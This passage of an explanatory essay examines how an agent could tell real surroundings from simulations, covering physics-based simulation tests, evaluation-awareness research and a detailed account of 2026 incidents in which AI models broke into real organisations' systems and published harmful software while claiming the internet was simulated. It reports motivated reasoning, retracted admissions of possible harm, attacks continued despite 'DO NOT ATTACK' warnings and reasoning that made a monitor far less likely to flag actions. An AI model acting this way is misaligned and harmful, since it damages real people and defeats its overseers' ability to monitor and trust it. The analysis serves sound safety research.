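| Imperfect simulation | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0104 | 0.000000005 |

One test lowers the robot's total credence in being simulated from 10 percent to 6.25 percent, but no number of independent tests can bring it below about 5.26 percent. The odds stay at 18 to 1 in favor of a real corridor over a perfect simulation, so the robot's credence in a perfect simulation rises slightly as its credence in an imperfect one falls.

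A test could also reveal a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone with the message that they are living in a simulation. But he distrusts the glitches people actually report, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports in a real world too. If a dusty lens causes an apparent flaw in one test out of a hundred when the corridor is real or perfectly simulated, detecting a flaw would raise the robot's credence in an imperfect simulation to about 81 percent.

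### Traces of a grid

To simulate the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The simulated regions are only a few millionths of a billionth of a metre wide. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) extrapolated the growth in computing and asked what we would observe if our universe were an early simulation of the same kind, on a much larger cubic grid.

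A grid limits how much energy a particle can have. In quantum physics, shorter waves have more energy, and waves on a grid can't be much shorter than the spacing between its points, just as a screen can't show a stripe narrower than a pixel. The most energetic particles observed by astronomers are cosmic rays, which become very rare above about 10²⁰ electronvolts. Particles can reach that energy only if the grid spacing is at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. Beane and colleagues also derived limits from the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, and from measurements of the strength of electromagnetism, but those limits were hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

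The proposed test relies on the fact that, in a cubic grid, a particle moving along the edges of the cubes has a slightly different energy from one moving diagonally with the same momentum. If the spacing is close to the limit, the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays should form a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid is much finer, the pattern disappears, because collisions with the faint microwave radiation that fills space keep protons below the energy needed to reveal it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible traces of advanced technology, describes the signal to look for as a statistically significant variation across the sky in the cutoff energy these collisions impose on protons.

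If astronomers searched for the pattern and didn't find it, that would count against a cubic grid with a spacing near 10⁻²⁷ metres, but hardly at all against a grid a thousand times finer. Beane and colleagues also assume that the simulators use the known method that needs the least computation. They concede that human physicists already correct for many of the errors this method causes, so probably only the earliest simulations of a universe would contain them. Finding the pattern would be evidence for a grid, but astronomers would still need a reason to think that somebody built it.

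Bostrom objects that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing. He expects simulators to generate convincing impressions from rough models of each observer's surroundings, and to alter instrument readings and data files where necessary. Beane and colleagues had already argued that simulators with finite resources must use a grid spacing greater than zero, so the simulated could in principle discover them. But that spacing could still be too small for anyone inside to measure, and a skeptic has no reason to grant that the simulators' resources are finite, since that is a claim about their world. The skeptic also has no reason to grant that they program much as human physicists do, which the test requires even though it doesn't strictly require their physics to resemble ours.

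### The cost of a simulated Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks whether anyone could afford to run the simulation. His calculation uses the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region can contain. For a region of radius R and mass M, the limit is

2πcRM / (ħ ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the Earth this is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave radiation in space, that is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The total is about 2.6 × 10⁵² joules, or what one would get by converting the entire mass of 140,000 suns into energy. Vazza estimates that every further time step would cost roughly as much again.

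Simulating the whole visible universe in this detail would take more energy than it contains. Vazza therefore considers an Earth with only as much detail as people's measurements require. Neutrinos set that level, because IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, records a few that have passed through the entire planet. Storing this coarser Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes. But the program would have to advance in extremely short time steps to follow the neutrinos, so even on a black hole, in theory the fastest possible computer, simulating one second would take a geologically long time.

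Vazza concludes that no universe with the same physics as ours could simulate ours, but he doesn't extend this to universes with different physics. When he varied six physical constants at random over 20 orders of magnitude, he found many combinations that would let somebody simulate the coarser Earth with a power budget modelled on that of a nuclear reactor. He compares us to conscious characters in the video game Pac-Man, who could never work out from their maze that the programmers' world has gravity or a third dimension. This is a large concession, because the constants in his formulas come from measurements made inside whatever world this is, and someone who doubts that the world is real has no reason to apply them to the simulators' world.

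Even simulators with our physics could use fewer resources by calculating less. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza in a commentary with the same title, and the Simulism blog post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* explains their position. They argue that Vazza calculated the resources needed to simulate a planet, whereas simulators only need to give their observers coherent experiences. A video game draws whatever the camera faces and doesn't calculate the molecules in the walls. Bostrom makes the same reply. Gwern's *Simulation Inferences* repeats Bostrom's rough estimate that simulating a world would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, whereas Vazza's fully detailed Earth takes 10⁷⁵ bits just to set up.

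Vazza anticipated this objection. Observers who compare their experiments need a consistent shared world, and he thinks keeping it consistent soon takes nearly as many resources as simulating a planet. Simulism calls this an assertion rather than an argument, which seems fair. The physicists at IceCube compare detector readings, and a simulator could invent consistent readings without tracking every neutrino through the Earth. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom acknowledged a harder case, in which people build devices that depend on microscopic events nobody observes, then check the results independently. The simulators would have to get a computer chip's output right, for example, though they wouldn't need to follow every electron.

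### Undecidable questions

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of computing power could simulate the universe. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms, mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and enough arithmetic to describe the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent, there are true statements that it can't prove. Faizal and colleagues infer that there are physical facts that no algorithm can determine. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe isn't a simulation.

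In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that following rules is different from proving things about them. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary pattern in the Game of Life will ever settle down, but a laptop can easily calculate the next step of any finite pattern. A simulator also only has to calculate the next step. Undecidability would prevent this only if getting from one state of nature to the next required answering an undecidable question, and Redden points out that there is no evidence of such a process.

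Faizal and colleagues supplement the formal theory of physics with a non-algorithmic "truth predicate", which identifies truths that the theory can't prove, and they propose that this predicate is part of nature. As evidence, they cite results such as a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But a proof that no single method works for all these systems doesn't show that any particular system does something a computer can't calculate. Their conclusion that the universe is not a simulation therefore rests on the assumption that nature is non-algorithmic.

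An agent couldn't confirm from its record alone that nature is non-algorithmic, because some program could produce any finite list of frames, even if only by storing the whole list and printing it. And if nature were non-algorithmic, this would rule out only simulators whose computers have the same limits as ours. Simulators in a world with non-algorithmic processes might build them into their machines. Others could leave out the uncomputable details that nobody inside could check.

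### A universe that simulates itself

In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), David Wolpert considers two conditions a universe might meet. Its changes over time might be computable, meaning that some program could calculate them, and it might contain a computer that can run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. He proves that a universe meeting the second condition can simulate any universe meeting the first. The two universes may have completely different laws, so the proof doesn't assume that the simulators' physics resembles ours. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets either condition.

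He also proves that a universe that meets both conditions can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. Wolpert uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to avoid an infinite regress, in which each simulated computer would have to run a simulation containing another computer. The theorem implies that a program can use a complete description of itself without containing an endless series of copies.

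A computer that calculates the state of the entire universe, including itself, at a given moment can finish only after that moment. Suppose that by noon a laptop had finished calculating the state of the universe at noon. Its memory at noon would have to contain a description of everything outside the laptop and also of that same memory. The contents of the memory would then be longer than themselves, which is impossible for any finite string of bits.

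If a universe contained a computer that simulated that whole universe, its people would exist both outside the computer and inside the calculation. Wolpert argues that they couldn't find out by experiment which they were. His proofs show that self-simulation involves no contradiction, but they concern an idealised universe that is deterministic and changes in discrete steps, so they don't show that it could happen in ours. Wolpert thinks that searches for grids or programming errors can give partial answers at best.

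In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson sees nothing in recent cosmology that would prevent a computer from simulating at least the part of our universe from which we can receive signals. This is compatible with Vazza's result, because a computer in another universe might be big enough.

### Simulators with known computers

A robot that suspects its own makers of simulating its surroundings is in a better position to test that suspicion than a physicist who suspects beings of an unknown kind. If the simulators are people, and the robot's beliefs about people are roughly right, then the simulators' physics is the physics in the textbooks. A skeptic would not grant the physicist that assumption, but it is part of the hypothesis the robot is testing, so the robot can use it to estimate what the simulators' computers can do.

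For example, a corridor with a volume of 100 cubic metres contains about 2.5 × 10²⁷ molecules of air. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need nearly 80 years to perform one operation for each molecule. The robot can therefore practically rule out, without doing any experiment, that people are simulating its corridor molecule by molecule. But they could be generating only what its camera sees. At 30 frames a second, with a million pixels per frame and a thousand operations per pixel, that would take 3 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, which an ordinary home computer can perform. The limits of human hardware therefore don't rule out this second kind of simulation, which is the kind engineers build.

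Many simulations lie between these extremes, and their builders have to leave things out to save money or effort. The robot should give less credence to the simulations that leave out more as the range of situations in which it has noticed nothing missing grows.

However, the builders also control the robot, so they can hide some of these limits from it. If their computer takes an hour to generate one second of corridor, they can pause the robot between frames. Its internal clock stops too, so its record doesn't show the delay. This also weakens Vazza's objection about running time, since only people outside the simulation would experience the wait.

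Bostrom notes that simulators could also deal with a visible error by rerunning the simulation from a saved point. Suppose an imperfect simulation shows the robot a flaw in 80 percent of runs, and the builders restore a saved copy of the robot whenever it notices one. They will need five runs on average to get one without a flaw. In the other four, the robot sees the flaw and may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation, but the builders then discard that copy. The robot they allow to continue remembers a clean test, just as a robot in a real corridor would.

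A robot that remembers a clean test will find this kind of simulation as hard to exclude as a perfect one. If half of the robot's original 5 percent credence in imperfect simulations went to this kind, no number of clean tests can bring its total credence in being simulated below about 7.7 percent.

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop might shut down a simulation, rather than restart it, if its inhabitants discovered they were simulated. Bostrom agrees that it would probably be wiser not to run a decisive experiment, if one existed.

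The builders can remove evidence without a rerun by editing the robot's memory. The robot can apply Bayes' rule only to the record it has now, which doesn't include deleted frames. A diary wouldn't help, because the builders could edit that too. They could also change how the robot reasons, so that it sees a flaw and finds nothing odd about it. Bostrom points out that human brains do something similar every night, when people usually fail to realise they are dreaming despite the bizarre events in their dreams.

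Using these powers takes effort. The builders have to find out that the robot has noticed something, which its behaviour may not show, and engineers running a cheap test may have no reason to care. A robot with good evidence about what engineers usually do can therefore assign low credence to being in a simulation whose builders hide their mistakes, but it can't get that evidence by examining the corridor.

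## How well do present AI systems tell real surroundings from simulated ones?

Engineers already use one of the tricks that Bostrom imagined, which is to rewind a simulation when its subject becomes suspicious. In Petri, a program for testing language models, one model plays the users and tools that the tested model responds to. If the tested model remarks that the situation looks like a test, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, and the tested model then continues with no record of its remark. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* on Petri, so a single test could contain one branch in which the model noticed that it was being tested and another in which it didn't.

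*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Developers measure it because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will produce misleading results. The measurements also give a rough idea of how well present systems distinguish real surroundings from simulated ones. The measure is only rough because a test can take place in real surroundings, as a driving test does on real roads. Some of the worst mistakes of 2026 came from models that knew they were being tested but were wrong about where the test was taking place.

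### How often models recognise a test

Many later studies use a method from Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), in which a model reads the full record of a session and judges whether it came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* puts models' accuracy on such direct questions at about 75 percent. If models are equally accurate on real and test sessions, a verdict of "test" triples the odds that the session is a test.

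Models also notice fakes without being asked. In early 2024, a tester slipped a sentence about the best pizza toppings into hundreds of pages of Paul Graham's writings and gave them to Claude 3 Opus. The model answered a question about pizza correctly, then added that somebody might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to see if it was paying attention. Nadeau thinks most of the fakes models have caught this way would look fake to a person too.

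Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) obtained much higher figures with Needham's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 judge its own sessions. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of sessions from each group of standard tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. A verdict of "test" therefore multiplies the odds that a session is a test by about 18. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

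Williams and colleagues then made a more realistic test by cutting off real conversations after a user's message and having the model under test write the next reply. On three measures of awareness (the direct question, remarks about being tested, and reasoning about who was overseeing the model), the rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. Even if its rate were 2.6 times as high in simulations, GPT-5.2 would flag only about 14 percent of them. A flag would then multiply the odds that a session was simulated by 2.6, and the absence of one would hardly change those odds.

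The simulated conversations were hard to recognise because they were replays of real ones, like the saved email session in the earlier example, and nearly everything in them was real. Replaying is harder when an agent uses tools, because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the saved session has no result for it. Williams and colleagues used another language model to generate the missing results, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. That figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the model generating the results had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool results and read-only network services.

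Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute got a similar result, with an important exception. They summarised real coding sessions from the institute and had a simulator act out the same tasks. When asked which of two sessions was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But models could still tell that a scenario was a test when it gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. They recognised it from the task, even though the simulated tools and users were convincing. This may be unavoidable, since few real users request such tasks.

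Researchers have studied robots less. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) had six models direct a simulated robot arm through laboratory and kitchen tasks with a hidden hazard, such as having only a child's toy box free to put a knife in. Early versions presented the hazard immediately, which often made models suspicious, so Alt put one or two dull tasks before it. After this change, when their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 percent of episodes that called for a single answer and 6 percent of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. They rarely mentioned that the scene was simulated, although the camera frames were not photorealistic.

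### Noticing without mentioning it

A model may internally represent a situation as a test without this showing in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such representations in six models whose parameters are public. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the network's internal activity between paired prompts to find a direction from "evaluator" to "real user", then scored new prompts by how far the resulting activity lay along that direction.

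In every model, this score at the best layer separated real users' prompts from those in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.7 is modest. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a typical test prompt's score multiplies the odds that it is a test by only about 1.3. The network may contain more information than one direction captures. But the honesty test's questions differ from real users' messages in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences.

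The internal signal was only weakly related to what the models wrote. At least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to the honesty test contained no sign of evaluation awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal score and such signs never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction correlated with them just as well. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed a network's activity towards the "evaluator" end, the model mentioned tests more often. The signal can therefore affect what a model writes, but a reply that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model hasn't detected one.

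### Exercises on the real internet

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered that its models had mistaken real surroundings for simulated ones. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well the model can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model must retrieve hidden data from a made-up company's network. The instructions for several exercises said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. Models reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

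Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, gave the first account. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish harmful software in a public repository, from which it expected the evaluation's made-up company to install it. It recognised that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates for its connections and because the computers showed the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. Fifteen outside machines installed the software, and the model used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security company's systems.

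Anthropic concluded in July that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

In September, after a closer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

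The main new evidence came from a test in which Anthropic gave each result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. Anthropic ran the same test on an unreleased research model from another of the incidents. That model had lost contact with its target, found that it could reach the internet, and spent a long time investigating whether the internet was real.

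| | Mythos 5, whole run | Research model, while investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances: points to a real system | 79% | 66% |
| Original run: points to a real system | 1% | 31% |
| Original run: points to a simulation | 72% | 38% |
| Original run: ambiguous or no view | 27% | 31% |

The gap between 79 percent and 1 percent overstates the bias. The original run had read instructions saying that there was no internet access, so it had good reason to judge its surroundings differently from the separate instances, which hadn't read them. The separate instances were also answering a direct question that the original run seldom considered.

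The instructions stayed the same throughout the run, but Mythos 5's answers changed. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had chosen its plan, about 88 percent of the answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, more than a thousand actions later. Most of the evidence that arrived in between suggested that the actions could affect real systems, so it can't explain the change.

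The research model did better in some ways, since it ran tests and gave some weight to the results on each side. One certificate matched the genuine one exactly, which suggested the internet was real, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75 percent of replays. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

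Knowing that a system is real doesn't always stop a model from acting against it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's website but carried on because it assumed the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted against the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading.

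### How the reasoning went wrong

The inference from the date is the easiest to check. A language model learns from text that ends before its release, so nearly every real computer it uses will show a later date than it expects. The model should compare how probable the date is on a real machine with how probable it is on a simulated one. Suppose that in 2026, 99 percent of real machines and 90 percent of simulated ones show the right year, because some testers set the clock to another year. Seeing "2026" then favours a real machine by a factor of 1.1. Mythos 5 instead compared the date with its own memory, and took its ignorance of recent events as a sign that its surroundings were simulated.

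The certificates were a somewhat better clue, because a test network that imitates websites may have to issue its own certificates. But real websites can also have certificates from issuers that a model doesn't recognize. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

A deeper problem was that the model counted opposite observations in favour of the same hypothesis. Things that looked odd, like the certificates, showed that the internet was simulated. When it found many genuine web addresses, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate. Probability theory doesn't allow both. If S is the simulation hypothesis and E is the observation that everything looks genuine, then

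P(S) = P(S | E) × P(E) + P(S | not-E) × P(not-E).

A model's credence that it is in a simulation, before it looks for oddities, is an average of its two possible credences afterwards. If the credence is 0.6 and would rise to 0.7 whatever the model saw, it should have been 0.7 already. So if finding an oddity raises the credence, finding none has to lower it.

A model can protect the hypothesis that it is in a simulation by supposing that the simulation is better than it first thought. The research model ended up supposing that it was in a sealed copy of the whole internet, with the clock set to the future. That would explain almost any observation, but each such addition lowers the hypothesis's prior probability, as Huemer argued about brains in vats. Without such additions, if the instructions had justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, ten independent clues, each twice as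 probable on the real internet, would have brought the odds to about even. The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, which left many opportunities to find such clues.

Both models also had a reason to prefer the answer that the internet was simulated, because they could then continue the exercise, whereas they had to stop if it was real. That preference shouldn't affect their credences, because what an agent wants doesn't change how probable its evidence is under each hypothesis. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that the pressure to finish was a major cause of what followed.

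A similar incident at AISI is further evidence that the errors were in one direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a real developer's software project, believing the developer was a character in the exercise.

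In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 many times whether this developer was real. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers of the models they tested. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 34 percent it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the developer must therefore be part of it, which assumes what it was trying to show. In 12 percent it again brought up the year 2026. In about 1 percent it treated agreement about dates between independent websites as a sign of staging, although, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

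Some of these arguments might have a little force, since a tester who wanted to plant a target could well give it such a file. But every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which is harder to excuse. Other models, including less capable ones from Anthropic, made the same mistakes less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more confident that the developer was simulated as its attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs and found net evidence for a link between the developer and the exercise in only one.

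Training may have contributed. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying, correctly, that the websites were fake. An assumption learned this way is accurate in training, but the model keeps it when it is used elsewhere. The final training also left out some exercises that rewarded models for accepting that a task was impossible, which Anthropic now considers a mistake.

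### Did the models believe it?

All this takes the models' reasoning at face value, but the text a model writes before it acts may not reflect what drives the action. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of those actions, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false translations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when it was told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

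Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. If a credence is whatever guides an agent's actions, the model doesn't seem to have been reporting its credence when it wrote about its surroundings. Another possible explanation is that the model thought its target was probably real but cared little about the harm. It would then act in the same way as a model that cared a great deal but was sure the target was fake.

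This indifference had limits. When the results included an explicit statement that the machine at the other end was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The research model's written reasoning clearly affected what it did. The model backed off every time Anthropic started that reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when the statement was that it was simulated.

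Järviniemi and colleagues found the widest gap between answers and actions. When a long run fills a model's memory, software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary in up to 16 places to make clear that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, when asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task without being asked, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, even with 16 edits. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. The trials were simulated, but the model considered whether its results were simulated in only 9 percent of them.

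There may be no single fact about what Mythos 5 believed. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that the probability a model assigns to the same case can depend on the line of reasoning it has followed. The July account was right that the model had good grounds at the start of the run for thinking it was in a simulation, because its developers had told it so. But a thousand actions later, it either believed this without justification or didn't believe it at all.

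However, the model's reasoning made one of Anthropic's automatic monitors much less likely to flag the model's actions. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 record when the reasoning was included, and about half when it was removed.

### Are newer models better?

Newer models behave better in reconstructions of these incidents. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true. The results are therefore hard to interpret, because nobody can safely repeat the experiment on the real internet.

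AISI had the same difficulty with its own 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their values were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

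In 89 percent of these runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. This doesn't show that it can tell fabricated results from real ones, since a model that always said so would score 100 percent. We also need to know how often models say this when nothing is fabricated. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI, which according to Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. This rate is low, but a company that runs millions of real tasks would have thousands in which the agent thinks its actions have no consequences.

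### What a 5 percent chance of being real forbids

While Mythos 5 was working towards publishing its software, Anthropic paused a copy of the run and asked how likely the target was to be real. The model answered 5 percent. It had also said that it wouldn't take its next step against a real target, so Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. It replied that 5 percent had been "a lazy hedge", that the true figure was 1 to 2 percent or less, and that the step, registering an account, did no harm. In cases like this, where the model had admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time.

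Neither figure would have justified publishing the software. Let p be the agent's credence that its surroundings are real, b the benefit of the action if they are simulated, and h the net harm if they are real. The expected value of acting is

(1 − p) × b − p × h,

which is positive only if p is less than b/(b + h). With p at 5 percent, the action is worth taking only if the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1, and that breaking into the computers of strangers does 1,000 units of harm. At 5 percent, the expected value is 0.95 − 50, or about −49. At 1 percent it is still about −9. The model would need a credence below about 0.1 percent before the attack broke even, and nothing it had seen could support such confidence.

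The same formula permits most of what agents do. If registering an account on a real website would do only 0.1 units of harm, the step taken alone has a positive expected value whenever the agent's credence that the website is real is below about 91 percent. An agent that refused every action with a conceivable victim would be useless, and even milder caution can leave harmless tasks undone. In Alt's robot tasks, two OpenAI models failed to finish between 19 and 28 percent of the harmless versions, often because they stopped to ask a question. But when the possible harm is large, as with the email assistant's folder, asking is worth the risk of leaving the task unfinished.

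Developers also have to consider that many copies of a model may reason the same way. If 1,000 copies each correctly estimate a 5 percent chance that their target is real, and they all attack, about 50 will attack someone real.

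## Would an agent in a simulation have false beliefs?

A premise of the standard skeptical argument is that if software generates the robot's corridor, the robot's belief that it faces an open door is false. Some philosophers deny this premise. If they are right, the robot may not have to rule out a simulation to be justified in believing in the door, because there would be a door either way. Whether they are right depends on how a word or an internal state comes to refer to one thing rather than another.

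### Could a brain in a vat mean vats by "vat"?

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat can't even think that it is in a vat.

Putnam began with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had any contact with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* entry gives his similar case about Mars, where there are no trees. A Martian who sees a tree-shaped splash of paint may form the same mental image a person has of a tree, but the Martian's image doesn't represent a tree. Such cases support the *causal theory of reference*, on which a word refers to something only if its use has the right kind of causal connection with that thing. In Putnam's best-known example, the lakes of a distant planet contain a liquid that seems just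 like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The people there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ, while ours refers to H₂O.

Suppose a universe contains only brains, a vat and a laboratory of supercomputers that stimulate the brains. It arose by chance, and the brains have always been there. The part of the computers' program that produces experiences of vats causes a brain to use the word "vat", so the brain's word refers to that part of the program. If the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it is claiming to be in one of the vats of its simulated world. That is false, because in that world it has a body and walks about. The sentence is also false when an ordinary person says it. It is therefore false whoever says it, so Putnam thought each of us can conclude that we are not brains in vats.

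The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is still far from clear what this proves. One common complaint is that, if the argument worked, we would not know our own language, since whether "vat" refers to vats or to bits would depend on facts we can't check. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, rejects this complaint. But even if I can know that my word "vat" refers to vats just by understanding it, I learn very little about my situation from that. A lost hiker knows that the sentence "I am here" is true without knowing where she is. The brain and the ordinary person can both truly say "I am not a brain in a vat", although their situations are very different.

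The skeptic can also choose other words. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) grants that "brain" may refer only to a kind of thing in the speaker's own surroundings, as "water" does, but he thinks that words such as "computer", "cause" and "friend" mean the same in any surroundings. An agent can therefore think that its inputs come from a computer simulation that somebody designed, and Putnam's argument doesn't show that this thought is false.

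The causal theory faces a further difficulty with robots, because the people who built the robot's simulator and labelled one of its files "door" had used real doors, whereas Putnam's brains have no engineers. One causal chain runs from real doors, through those people, to the robot's word. Another runs from the file to the robot's camera input. The causal theory doesn't settle which chain determines what the word refers to. Chalmers makes the related criticism that the theory requires some causal connection without saying which kind is enough. For example, chemists who spoke of "phlogiston" had causal contact with burning wood, but their word referred to nothing.

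### Tables made of bits

Chalmers nevertheless agrees with another of Putnam's suggestions, that a lifelong brain in a vat would have mostly true beliefs. He argues for it without relying on a theory of reference.

His argument divides the hypothesis of a lifelong simulation into three claims:

- Beings outside our space and time created the physical world.
- Computation underlies its physics.
- Our minds lie outside physical space but exchange inputs and outputs with it.

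Chalmers argues that tables would still exist in a simulation, because the simulation hypothesis combines three claims and none of them implies that tables don't exist. The first is that a creator made the world. Many religious people believe this and still believe that they have hands. The second is that physical things are made of bits. If physicists found bits beneath the quarks, they would say that tables are made of bits, much as they now say that tables are made of atoms. The third is that the mind is outside the physical world and interacts with it. Descartes believed this and still believed that he had a body. The third claim could easily be true of a robot in a simulated corridor, since its control program may run on a different computer from the one that generates the corridor. In that case, nobody inside the corridor would find the program by opening the robot's simulated head.

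One objection is that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate a physical world could underlie a real one, whatever the reason for running it. To do so, its processes must also be connected in the right way to someone's experiences. A person beside the computer is correct to say that there is no rain in it, because she uses "rain" to refer to the rain outside. For someone who has always lived in the simulation, "rain" refers to what falls there, which does make simulated hair wet.

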